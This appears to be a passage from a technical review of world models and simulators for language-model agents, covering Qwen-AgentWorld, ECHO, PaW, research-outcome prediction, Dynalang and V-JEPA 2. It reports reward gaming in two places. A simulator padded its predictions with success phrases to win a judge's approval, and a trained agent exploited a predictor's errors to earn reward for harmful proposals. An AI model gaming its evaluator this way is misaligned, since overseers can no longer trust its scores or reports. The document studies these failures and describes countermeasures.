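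In one version of the method, the agent receives no training and chooses K by reasoning about the situation. In the other, reinforcement learning teaches it when to look ahead, with a reward of

r = r_env − λ_K K − λ_step.

Here r_env is the reward from the task, λ_K is the penalty for each imagined step and λ_step is the penalty for each real one. Looking ahead is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success enough to outweigh the penalty for the imagined steps.

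When Liu and colleagues fixed the simulation depth, predictions in ALFWorld became less accurate with each additional step, and the agent's success rate peaked at three steps. Letting the agent choose the depth produced more successes with less computation. Without additional training, an agent based on Qwen3-8B solved 41 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 19 percent for the same model reasoning and acting without a simulator and 29 percent for RAP. The agent's simulator had been trained on expert demonstrations from ALFWorld, though, so some information from them could reach the agent through the predictions.

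The trained version reached 89 percent, against 82 percent for the best competing method, but this comparison does not isolate the value of foresight. Without the reinforcement learning stage, the result fell to 71 percent, the same as for an agent trained only to imitate experts. Most of the gain therefore came from practice in the environment, which the imitation-trained agent did not have. A fairer baseline would receive the same reinforcement learning with K fixed at zero.

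Greater depth also doesn't reveal what an agent doesn't know about the present. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver changing lanes, for whom a simulator may generate only futures in which the blind spot is empty. On the crowded server from earlier, if there is a 1 percent chance that the disk is too full, ten sampled rollouts will all show a successful installation about 90 percent of the time. The agent would do better to ask how much free space there might be, and then check. Kumar and colleagues built simple trackers that could answer such questions in three text games, and agents performed better with access to them. The trackers relied on hand-written rules, so it remains to be shown that a learned world model can also report its uncertainty.

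### One simulator for seven kinds of environment

Li and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of episodes per environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* used more than 10 million recorded interactions and covered seven domains with a single model: software tools, web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. The recordings came from virtual machines on which agents worked through automatically generated tasks, from public logs and from Alibaba's own agents. The Qwen Team trained the model in two sizes, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters.

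The first of three training stages continued ordinary next-token training on the recordings, along with texts on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, because a model can't simulate a hospital's records system without knowing some medicine. Many tools repeat their input, and a model learns little from predicting the repetition. The Qwen Team therefore compared the words in each action with those in the reply and trained on only 5 percent of the text in replies that merely repeated the action.

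In the second stage, the model learned from 7,094 examples to reason in writing before predicting. This reasoning can be long. In one terminal example, the agent requests a page from a local web server and passes the result to a program that reads structured data. To predict the output, the model must infer that a missing package prevented the server from starting, that the request will fail silently, and that the program will therefore receive empty input and print a particular error.

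The third stage was reinforcement learning on about 92,000 trajectories. Another language model judged each prediction, and for some of the data a program also checked whether it was correct. The simulator soon learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding phrases to its predictions such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The Qwen Team countered this with the program's checks, stricter instructions to the judge and a rule that only the predicted reply itself counted.

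To measure the result, the team built AgentWorldBench from 2,170 moments in real agent runs. A simulator receives the history and the next action, and a judge, GPT-5.2, compares its prediction with what the environment actually returned. The judge gives 1 to 5 points for each of five qualities:

- format, meaning that the reply follows the conventions of the environment;
- factuality, meaning that file contents, search results and other stated facts are correct;
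- consistency with itself and with earlier turns;
- realism, meaning that it behaves and reads like the real environment;
- quality, meaning that it leaves out nothing important and adds no padding.

The score is the average, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The judge requires an exact match where the history determines the answer, such as when a command prints a file that the agent wrote earlier. For details that no simulator could predict, such as process numbers and timestamps, a plausible value is enough.

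The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.71, compared with 54.74 for the same base model without this training and 58.25 for GPT-5.4, the best model from another company in the comparison. Training helped the smaller model more, raising its score from 47.73 to 56.39. The lead over GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much, especially since the team had trained its model on the same five criteria. Two other judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, so a quirk of GPT-5.2 is unlikely to explain the result, but Qwen-AgentWorld still had the advantage of training on the criteria. The improvement over the base model is better evidence, and separate rule-based checks supported it.

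The gains varied by domain. The larger model did not improve on software tools (68.31 before training and 68.24 after). On search it rose from 30.81 to 37.82, the best score of any model but little more than half the best scores for software tools and software engineering. A terminal's reply mostly follows from the commands and files before it, whereas a search engine's reply depends on the current contents of the web. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found in WebShop, and more training of the same kind seems unlikely to solve the problem.

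Training in one domain also raised scores in another. When the Qwen Team applied reinforcement learning to terminal recordings alone, starting from a model without world-model training, its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 and its search score from 20.2 to 32.0. The team attributes this to general knowledge of how environments respond. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, too soon for the model to have learned much about search engines from terminals. It may mainly have learned to apply what it already knew, or to write in the way the judge preferred.

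### Training agents inside the simulator

A simulator can be useful for practice even if some of its replies are false. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) gives the example of an agent learning to use a weather service. It matters little whether the simulated forecast for Seattle is true, as long as the agent learns to choose the right tool, supply the right city and date, and read the answer correctly. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) describes a simulator that works without access to the environment it imitates, using only tool descriptions, the interaction history and a sample transcript. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), agents trained in this way did better on OfficeBench, a test of office tasks, than agents trained in the real environment. The survey suggests this is because simulated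 replies are more consistent than those of a noisy real system.

The experiments in *Qwen-AgentWorld* help show when practice in simulation works. In the first, the team expanded a few recordings from OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles tasks such as scheduling and email, into 4,000 simulated environments. OpenClaw had not appeared in the simulator's training. After practicing in these environments, a 35-billion-parameter agent improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval, a test of such tasks. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model not trained as a simulator, simulated the environments instead, the agent reached only 66.7. On a second test, QwenClawBench, the agent's score rose from 47.9 to 55.0 with the trained simulator but was 47.8 with the general model. Only the simulator differed between these runs, which is good evidence that the simulator's quality matters.

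Simulation alone did not help on Tool Decathlon, a test involving 32 software applications, where the agent's score fell from 32.4 to 31.5. The team then gave the simulator control instructions for each task to return occasional errors, split long answers over several pages or withhold intermediate results. The instructions also specified the final state that counted as success. With them, the agent scored 36.1. On MCPMark, another test of tool use, the score rose from 21.5 to 24.6 without the instructions and to 33.8 with them. The instructions made the tasks harder and also gave the simulator more information about the situation it was supposed to imitate, and the experiment can't show which of these led to the higher scores.

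Because the simulator was weak on facts, the team trained the web search agent on invented ones. It built 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows, and the simulator answered searches about them. The agent could not answer from memory, because the answers existed nowhere else, and it was less likely to mistake an invented fact for a real one later. The team tested the agent on WideSearch, in which agents collect information from the real web into tables. The score combines the share of the agent's table entries that are correct with the share of required entries it found. Training with the simulator raised the 35-billion-parameter agent's score from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 for an agent that practiced with a live search engine for the same 60 training steps.

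The two agents' tasks also differed, so this result doesn't establish that simulated search is better practice than real search. The team had told the simulator to return previews that hinted at an answer without giving it, so the agent had to open the full pages. By the end, the simulation-trained agent was opening about four pages per task, up from 2.5, while the agent with live search had cut back to 1.5 because real previews often sufficed. WideSearch rewards thoroughness, so the simulator's less informative previews may explain the whole difference. An experiment could separate the two explanations by limiting the live search engine's previews in the same way. For now, the result shows that it is useful to be able to redesign an environment, which simulators make easy.

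All the final tests used real environments, so learning only the simulator's peculiarities would not have helped an agent. The Qwen Team also found that training a model to predict environments can make that same model a better agent, without a separate simulator.

### Predicting the results of research

Simulation could save the most time and computing where each real action requires a lot of them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, applied it to experiments on language models themselves, where an action is a change to how a model is trained or run and the outcome is the change in its performance. They collected 2,653 such experiments from nine research settings. The experiments had used almost 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. They asked Claude Opus 5 to estimate the likely gain from a description of a proposed change, with or without records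 of earlier experiments, and did not train a simulator.

The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the experiments matches the real one and 0 if the two are unrelated. Over five settings, the correlation averaged 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. Records from other settings helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate comparison. In one setting, more reasoning raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records to the low-effort version raised it to 0.89, so the model mainly lacked experience of the setting.

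Better predictions led to better choices of experiments. Wang and colleagues had the model select three experiments out of sixteen. With records from the same setting, the gain lost by missing the best experiment was on average 58 percent smaller than without them. In a simulated research program limited to 24 experiments, the best improvement found was 16 percent larger with records than without.

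### How agents exploit a simulator's errors

Choosing the action with the best prediction favors actions that the simulator overrates. Suppose eight proposed experiments are equally good, and their predictions have random errors with standard deviation σ. The highest prediction will be about 1.4σ too high on average, even if the simulator's errors average zero. In planning, this leads to one poor choice, and the agent sees the real result before choosing again. In training, the overestimate becomes a reward, so the agent learns to propose more actions that the simulator overrates. This is the model bias described earlier.

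Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, measured how far this can go. They used reinforcement learning to teach a model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose improvements to the training of other language models. They estimated that testing every proposal in a typical run of this kind would cost more than $16 million. GPT-6 Sol therefore predicted the gain from each proposal, using 100 records of real experiments, and the reward depended on the prediction. The problem follows from a simple identity:

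average real gain = average predicted gain + average (real gain − predicted gain).

Training increases the first term on the right but uses no information about the second. If the second term falls as fast as the first rises, the agent will seem to keep improving when it is not.

With the 100 records fixed, GPT-6 Sol identified the better of two proposals from the agent 72 percent of the time after 16 training steps, but only 37 percent of the time after 128 steps, which is worse than chance. GPT-6 Sol had not changed, but the agent had moved toward proposals that GPT-6 Sol misjudged. One was a change of optimizer (the rule that adjusts a network's weights) for a small model called NanoChat. On a standardized scale, GPT-6 Sol predicted a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 from this change, but the actual result was a loss of 1.46. The change rose from 30 percent of the agent's NanoChat proposals to 79 percent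 by step 64.

A simulator can fail when it has to invent replies to unfamiliar actions. As the agent explores states not covered by the simulator's training, the replies resemble the real environment's less and less, which *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* calls hallucination drift.

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues tested pausing training at intervals to run the proposals that the predictor rated highest and add the results to its records. After the first pause, the share of NanoChat proposals with the harmful optimizer change fell to 8 percent. At step 128 the predictor still chose correctly 61 percent of the time. On held-out tasks with conventional language models, which write one token at a time, the agent's proposals improved performance by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, compared with 6.5 for proposals from GPT-6 Sol itself.

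The choice of what to check seems to matter. When Lin and colleagues ran randomly chosen proposals instead, with the same total of 200 real experiments, the average gain was 10.8. Their explanation is that random checks can miss the overrated proposals that training is about to reinforce. However, collecting all 200 records before training and never checking again gave a higher gain of 14.8, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The drop in the fixed predictor's accuracy from 72 to 37 percent is stronger evidence for checking than the final gains are.

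## Experiments that train one language model both to act and to predict

A simulator that stays fixed while an agent learns can wrongly predict the results of most new actions the agent tries. Joint training avoids this because the agent acts in the real terminal or website and the same network learns to predict the responses, so the training examples change as the agent does. However, the agent has to carry out every action for real. Most of the finished agents never write out a prediction, so any benefit from learning to predict has to come through the weights that acting and predicting share.

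### Execution traces and early experience

Meta's Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters, appeared in 2025. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Meta trained it on recorded actions and observations from Python interpreters and Docker containers (isolated environments for running programs) so that it could simulate a program's execution step by step. A trace of a running program contains information that its source code doesn't. For example, a line that adds a price to a total is the same on every pass through a loop, but the trace records that the total went from 12 to 19 on one pass. To predict the trace, the network has to keep track of the program's state.

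*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) used training data closer to the agent's own behavior. Starting from situations in expert demonstrations, the agent tries its own actions and learns to predict the results. Training requires no rewards, and the finished agent needs no simulator. The paper presents the method as a lightweight warm-up for later training.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model both to act and to predict as it answered questions with a search tool. It averaged 40.2 percent across seven question sets, compared with 38.2 percent for the same model trained only to imitate reasoning and actions. The small advantage remained after both versions received reinforcement learning, with scores of 48.4 and 46.1 percent. Some of the advantage may come from the additional training examples rather than from learning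 to predict.

Both of these methods teach prediction in a separate stage. ECHO, which Shrivastava and colleagues published in May 2026, teaches it during reinforcement learning.

### The joint loss, step by step

In each round of ECHO's training, the model attempts a task 16 times. Every attempt produces a transcript in which commands alternate with the terminal's replies, and a test at the end gives the attempt a reward r of 1 or 0. The underlying algorithm, Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

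A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

GRPO makes the commands in attempts with a positive A more likely and those in attempts with a negative A less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, their results don't differ, so the model learns nothing from the task. This is common on hard tasks. An agent with a 2 percent chance of success on each attempt fails all 16 about 72 percent of the time.

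ECHO adds a second term to the quantity that training minimizes:

L = L_policy + λ · L_observation.

L_policy is the GRPO loss on the tokens of the agent's own commands. L_observation is the average of −log p over the tokens the terminal returned, where p is the probability the network assigned to each token before receiving it as input. The weight λ sets how much L_observation contributes to the total loss.

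Suppose the terminal answers an install command with only two tokens, "disk" and "full". The network gave "disk" a probability of 0.5 and, having read "disk", gave "full" a probability of 0.8. Then

L_observation = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.8) / 2 = (0.69 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.46.

With λ at 0.05, this adds 0.023 to the total loss. The weight update raises both probabilities. Once they reach 0.9 and 0.95, the observation loss is 0.08 and adds only 0.004, so prediction has less influence on training as the model gets better at it. The network learns to predict the reply even if all 16 attempts failed. This takes little extra compute, because the network already computes these probabilities when it reads the reply as context for its next command.

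When the program that passes commands to the terminal can't parse one, it adds a warning in fixed wording to the transcript. ECHO leaves these warnings out of the loss because the model memorizes them within about 60 training steps and then learns nothing more from them. The output of the commands themselves, such as file names, test failures and error messages, differs from task to task and remains informative.

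Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values of λ from 0.001 to 0.2 and found that 0.01 to 0.05 worked well. With smaller values, the prediction loss fluctuated or even rose. At 0.1 the agent's performance stalled or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed, with the agent issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but useless. The observation loss does not directly reward such commands, since it only adjusts predictions of replies that have already arrived. More likely, a large λ causes the prediction task to overwrite weights the agent needs for choosing commands.

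### ECHO on Terminal-Bench 2.0

The main test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, with five attempts at each. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.27 | 5.17 | 10.79 |
| Qwen3-8B after 15,000 expert demonstrations | 5.62 | 7.64 | 7.87 |

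ECHO roughly doubled GRPO's low success rate in the first two rows. For the smaller model, it succeeded in 23 of 445 attempts, compared with 12 for GRPO. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, which makes this comparison less reliable. The results are more reliable on 100 easier tasks of the same kind as the training tasks, where ECHO raised the success rate from 54.9 to 63.7 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 60.3 to 65.0 percent for Qwen3-14B.

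In the last row, ECHO had only one more success than GRPO. The model may already have learned from the demonstrations much of what it would otherwise have learned from the terminal's output. On the easier tasks, Qwen3-8B did as well when trained with ECHO and no demonstrations as it did with demonstrations and GRPO (63.7 and 63.5 percent).

ECHO also made the models better at predicting. Shrivastava and colleagues measured the loss per token on the terminal's replies to commands from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. With ECHO, Qwen3-14B's loss fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on the familiar kind of task and from 0.30 to 0.23 on a harder set. GRPO alone, which trains only on rewards, improved the agents but barely changed this loss. This is consistent with the theorem that capable agents must contain a world model, because the theorem guarantees an accurate model only in agents that reliably achieve long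 goals, and these agents mostly failed at hard tasks.

In a further experiment, the researchers switched off the rewards and trained their best 8B model for 100 more steps on the observation loss alone. Its success rate rose by 10.0 points from about 11 percent on a set of Python tasks, and by 5.2 points on another set of terminal tasks, as long as they discarded attempts with malformed commands. On a third set it fell by 3.9 points. These figures come from the best point in each run, which makes the results look better, and the model had already learned from rewards before this experiment.

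### Choosing what to predict

Much of what an environment returns is unpredictable, and ECHO's loss trains the network hardest on those tokens. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that occurred, and it pushes the network toward that token with strength 1 − p. If the network gave a process number a probability of 0.001, the push is 0.999, although the network can never learn to predict that number. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) proposed the loss 1 − p instead, which changes the push to p(1 − p), or about 0.001 for the process number.

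The paper's method, PaW, also ignores every token with a probability above 0.2, on the grounds that the model already predicts it well enough. It would skip both tokens of "disk full" in the example above, and it trains most strongly on tokens just under the cutoff. It trains on the replies to only the 75 percent of actions about which the model was most uncertain. For each task, it sets λ to 1 minus the agent's average reward as a share of the maximum, so that prediction counts most on tasks where the agent does worst.

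Lu and colleagues tested PaW on ALFWorld's household tasks and WebShop's simulated shopping site, averaging results over three training runs. Adding PaW to GRPO raised the success rate of a 1.5B-parameter model from 70.0 to 77.9 percent on ALFWorld and from 60.6 to 68.6 percent on WebShop. A 7B model gained 3.0 points on ALFWorld and 4.0 on WebShop. On questions that require a search engine, the gain was 0.9 points at both sizes tested. The largest gain was for Llama3.2-3B on WebShop, which rose from 4.0 to 62.2 percent. When trained with rewards alone, this model had almost nothing to learn from because it hardly ever succeeded.

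When the researchers put the ordinary −log p loss back into PaW, the 1.5B model did worse than with GRPO alone (68.5 percent on ALFWorld and 57.2 percent on WebShop). This is weak evidence against ECHO, because ECHO gives that loss a much smaller weight. PaW's weight, λ, is close to 1 for a failing agent, while ECHO's runs were already collapsing at a weight of 0.2.

Another approach is to train the model to predict only the parts of a reply that matter for later decisions. In *Model What Matters* (October 2026), Ran, Chen and colleagues split each reply into sentences or blocks of a web page. They scored each part by how probable the agent's actual next response would have been if the agent had seen only that part. Parts that scored more than half a standard deviation above the reply's average became prediction targets, and targets the model already predicted well were given less weight.

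| Model and test | GRPO | GRPO with ECHO's loss | GRPO with selected targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, simple questions | 44.6% | 44.3% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, multi-step questions | 18.9% | 17.7% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | 37.8% | 40.4% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, simple questions | 45.9% | 48.8% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, multi-step questions | 35.8% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 43.8% | 45.0% | 47.2% |

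Selected targets gave the best results throughout. Ran and colleagues also conclude that predicting full replies is unstable, because adding ECHO's loss sometimes did worse than GRPO alone. The largest such drop in the table, on multi-step questions, comes mostly from how the scores were averaged. One of the four question sets, Bamboogle, has only 125 questions but counts as much as sets with thousands, and the model trained with ECHO's loss answered five fewer of them correctly than the one trained with GRPO alone. Without Bamboogle, the averages are 18.8 percent for GRPO alone, 18.5 percent with ECHO's loss and 21.2 percent with selected targets.

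The selection rule keeps whatever agrees with the agent's next response, whether or not that response was sensible, a weakness the researchers partly acknowledge. If an agent overlooks the line "No space left on device" and repeats the installation, the line would probably get a low score, so the agent would get no practice predicting it.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) notes that all these methods still judge a prediction by how closely it matches the real reply. Its own method uses a separate world model to predict the reply to each of several candidate actions, and values each prediction by its effect on the chance of completing the task. The paper suggests that the two uses of a world model could be combined.

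### A wider range of attempts

Predicting replies can also change how an agent explores. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues added the observation loss earlier, when a model learns to imitate recorded transcripts, in *Don't Mask the Environment* (September 2026). They trained models on 50,000 terminal transcripts, in which replies made up about 45 percent of the tokens. One version learned only from the actions, and the other learned from actions and replies with equal weight. They then gave both versions the same GRPO training, without the observation loss, and ran 16 attempts at every Terminal-Bench 2.0 task.

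| Model after GRPO | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, imitated actions only | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, also predicted replies | 7.2% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, imitated actions only | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, also predicted replies | 11.0% | 27.0% |

The 8B model that had predicted replies succeeded less often per attempt but solved 24 different tasks rather than 21. Both differences are a little under two standard errors, which don't include variation between training runs. The 4B model's improvement per attempt is clearer and carried over to 225 code-editing tasks, where success per attempt rose from 9.7 to 13.9 percent.

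The models trained to predict replies kept their probabilities spread more evenly across possible commands. The extra variety was in the options and file paths rather than in the choice of program at the start of a command, so sixteen attempts covered more variants. Making the other 8B model's choices more random, until its overall uncertainty was the same, did not eliminate the gap.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues traced the difference to the first steps of imitation. At first, the weight changes that improved actions also improved predictions. The cosine similarity between the two gradients (1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated) was 0.83, but it fell to about zero within 10 to 20 steps. After that, learning the actions no longer taught the model to predict, and the model trained only on actions ended up predicting the terminal worse than before training.

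Practice on any text resembling terminal output might preserve the variety just as well as practice on real replies. Replacing the replies with ones from other transcripts lowered success per attempt before reinforcement learning (GRPO) from 7.9 to 3.7 percent, but replacing them with unrelated computer logs left it at 7.9 percent. The paper doesn't report how the model trained on the logs performed after GRPO, which is when the benefit of real replies appears.

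The same researchers retested ECHO on models that had already been trained to imitate actions. The 8B model succeeded in 9.6 percent of attempts with ECHO and 12.3 percent with GRPO, although it solved slightly more tasks with ECHO when given 16 attempts. This result and the tiny gain that Shrivastava and colleagues found after expert demonstrations suggest that ECHO improves reliability most in models with little practice in a terminal.

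### Qwen-AgentWorld's warm-up and the missing comparison

The Qwen Team used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter language model on one task, predicting the environment's next reply in a recorded transcript. The model took no actions and called no tools during this stage. The team then tested it as an agent without further training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 33.25 | 39.55 |
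| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 64.47 | 67.86 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software repair) | 42.18 | 47.42 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 33.38 | 46.17 |
| Claw-Eval (personal assistant tasks) | 53.60 | 64.88 |
| QwenClawBench (personal assistant tasks) | 39.76 | 49.43 |
| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | 62.29 | 71.25 |

The same warm-up raised the share of correct stated forecasts from 69.9 to 78.3 percent, as mentioned earlier. In one Terminal-Bench task, the model had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected the list's address as unknown. Before the warm-up, the model predicted that a routing rule would fix this, and it tried one routing setting after another until time ran out. After the warm-up, it correctly predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the routing rules, so it added the address to the list of known recipients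 and passed.

The scores can't establish that foresight caused the gains, although it ought to help in this way. They compare one model before and after additional reinforcement learning, without a control model that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on another task, such as mathematics. Reinforcement learning can make a model reason more carefully about any subject. The Qwen Team points out that scores rose even on function calling and assistant tasks, which the prediction data did not include. That result is equally consistent with a general skill of foresight and a general improvement in reasoning.

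In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of control on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They rewarded one copy for predicting the next reply in ALFWorld. A second copy got the same training but was rewarded for matching a reply from another point in the data. A third copy got rewards decided by coin flips.

| Rewards | Correct predictions | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
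|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| For predicting the true reply | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| For predicting a mismatched reply | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The mismatched replies made the model much worse at prediction yet preserved 89 percent of the gain in success per attempt. Coin flips, which contain no information about ALFWorld, preserved 73 percent. Much of the improvement came from the model wasting fewer steps. Before training, 63 percent of its steps led to no action, often because it had written a command that the environment could not carry out. After any of the three kinds of training, this fell to between 14 and 20 percent, and the model also repeated itself less. In a harder version of the test, which did not list the available actions, the model rewarded for true replies did worst, at 9.0 percent against 14.5 for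 mismatched replies and 14.3 for coin flips.

These results cast doubt on how much of the Qwen Team's gains came from better prediction, but the 89 percent figure may not apply to their model. It was larger and already solved a third of the Terminal-Bench tasks, so it probably had fewer malformed commands to correct.

In both PaW and the main test by Che and colleagues, accurate prediction gave a modest advantage on ALFWorld when everything else was equal. Success was higher with correct replies than with incorrect ones, by 5.7 points in PaW and 2.8 points in the test by Che and colleagues. PaW's controls still seem to contradict this audit, because the 1.5B model's success with shuffled replies was 72.2 percent, much closer to GRPO's 70.0 than to PaW's 77.9, and random tokens gave no benefit. But Lu and colleagues' baseline had received the same reinforcement learning and had presumably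 already learned to write valid commands, so the fair comparison is between correct and incorrect replies.

### Does the agent have to state its forecast?

ECHO and PaW improve agents that never write down predictions, while *Internalizing the Future* describes a problem that can arise when agents do. After fine-tuning on examples that contained forecasts, the 2B model wrote plausible-looking predictions that were often wrong. It averaged 37.4 percent on the seven question sets, slightly below the 38.2 percent it reached without forecasts.

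To remedy this, the researchers started before fine-tuning. They inserted summaries of what would happen next into agent transcripts totaling 200 billion tokens and trained the model on these first. The summaries raised the average from 38.2 to 39.9 percent even when the model wrote no forecasts, and writing forecasts raised it further, to 41.8 percent. After reinforcement learning, the full method reached 50.6 percent. A model with the same early training that wrote no forecasts reached only 45.2 percent, less than the 46.1 percent of a model whose early training had no summaries. The summaries' benefit therefore lasted only in the models that wrote forecasts.

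During reinforcement learning, the model also states its confidence q that it will succeed. If I is 1 for success and 0 for failure, its reward for this is

I − (q − I)².

A model that states 80 percent confidence earns 0.96 if it succeeds and loses 0.64 if it fails. Its expected reward is highest when its stated confidence equals its actual chance of success. Xing's team warned that a network trained on both outcomes and rewards can become too optimistic, and a rule like this could counter that. Here, however, the model also earns a bonus for the steps at which it states high confidence, so the training does not reward accuracy alone.

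### From terminals to physical environments

In text environments, the observation loss adds little computation. In PaW, it increased the training time per step by about 2 percent, and the agent runs exactly as it would without the loss. Several features of these environments make this possible, and a robot's surroundings lack most of them.

A terminal's reply consists of tokens that the network can already produce, but to predict camera images, a designer has to turn them into tokens or choose another loss. Unpredictable detail, which already called for clipping and selection in text, is also a far larger problem in images, because shadows and textures can fill most of an image, while a process number takes up only a few tokens of a reply.

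Terminals also mostly wait for the next command, so their output depends mostly on that command. In a kitchen, water keeps boiling while the robot decides what to do, so what its camera shows next depends on its action, how long it took to decide, and what other people do.

GRPO compares many attempts at the same task, so each attempt should begin from the same state. A new container provides that state within seconds, but a robot's surroundings can't always be reset, for example after it breaks a cup. Learning from recorded transcripts is easier to transfer to robots, since they also produce recordings. A convincing test would train one robot model on the actions alone, a second on the actions and what the camera showed next, and a third on the same actions with camera images from other recordings. If the second model did better than the third, it would have learned something from the consequences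 of the actions.

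## Experiments that join language with images, video and robot control

When an agent works in a terminal, its instructions, its commands and the environment's replies are all text, so one network can process them in the same way. A robot receives instructions in words but sees through a camera and acts by moving motors, so its designers have to decide what to use language for. Language can help a world model predict what the agent will see, describe the action the model should simulate, or only name the task.

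### Learning what words imply about the future

Most early agents that understood language treated it as instruction. They received a sentence such as "pick up the blue block" and learned which movements earned a reward. But people also say things like "I put the bowls away", which does not tell an agent what to do. An agent that is cleaning up should move on to the next job, while one that is serving dinner should fetch the bowls. In *Learning to Model the World With Language*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2023) argued that the link between such a sentence and the right action is hard to learn from rewards alone, and that an agent can more easily learn to predict from the sentence that there are bowls behind the cabinet door.

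The Dynalang agent extends the third version of Dreamer. At every time step it receives one camera frame and one language token, so a sentence arrives over several steps while the agent keeps moving. An encoder compresses the frame and the token into a latent state, and the world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action. It must also reconstruct the frame, the token and the reward, so the latent state has to contain information about all three. If the agent reads that a book is in the bedroom and later sees it there, it can learn to connect the sentence with what it sees, even if the book earns no reward.

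The researchers tested Dynalang in HomeGrid, a simulated house with 38 tasks, such as finding an object or opening a trash bin. Hints at random moments told the agent where something was, how a bin opened or that it was walking the wrong way. Dynalang scored higher with the hints than with the task description alone. R2D2, an agent without a world model, received the same words and scored lower as they became more varied. In Messenger, a game whose manual describes its changing rules, Dynalang was the only one of four agents to make real progress on the hardest stage. These results come from just two training runs per agent.

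R2D2 has no world model, so it can't show whether the words need to enter one. Lin and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping Dreamer's world model for images but giving the words only to the policy. This agent did much worse than Dynalang on the easiest stage of Messenger, as did several versions that processed the text with T5, a pretrained language model. Linking the words to the world model's predictions therefore mattered, at least in a simple game.

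Dynalang's world model can also learn from text alone, with zeros in place of images and actions. After pretraining on two million short stories, Dynalang did better on Messenger's second stage than with T5's word representations. It was less successful with realistic images. In scans of real homes, it followed more navigation instructions than R2D2 but was not competitive with specialized systems, many of which had learned from expert demonstrations.

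### V-JEPA 2: planning toward a picture

Assran and colleagues started from video, with no language or rewards. They trained V-JEPA 2 on 22 million videos and images, including more than a million hours of video. In the first stage, which fills in missing parts of clips, an encoder E represents the visible part x, a predictor P estimates the representation of the missing part, and training minimizes

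|P(E(x)) − E′(y)|,

the sum of the absolute differences. Here y is the complete clip, E′ is the slowly changing copy of the encoder, and only the missing parts count.

For the second stage, the researchers froze the 1-billion-parameter encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on the robot recordings, which came from Droid, a public dataset in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. The recordings needed no labels and included failed attempts. Seven numbers describe the position and orientation of the robot's hand and how far its gripper is open, and an action is the change in those numbers between two frames. The predictor learns to estimate the next latent state from the current one, the hand's position and the action. The researchers also trained it to predict two steps in a row, using its first prediction as input for the second.

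To plan toward a goal picture with latent state z_g, the system searches for the actions that minimize

|P(a_1, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g|,

where z is the current latent state and s the state of the hand. It draws 800 random candidates, keeps the best, draws new ones near them and repeats this for ten rounds.

The tests used robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. For comparison, the researchers trained Octo on all of Droid and also gave it goal pictures. Octo is a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and a goal directly to movements without predicting their results. The table shows the share of 20 attempts that succeeded.

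| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few attempts, but V-JEPA 2's lead is large on most of the tasks. For the last two tasks, though, the researchers supplied extra pictures of the object in the gripper and near its destination, because planning so many steps ahead remains difficult. They also tried several camera positions until they found one that worked.

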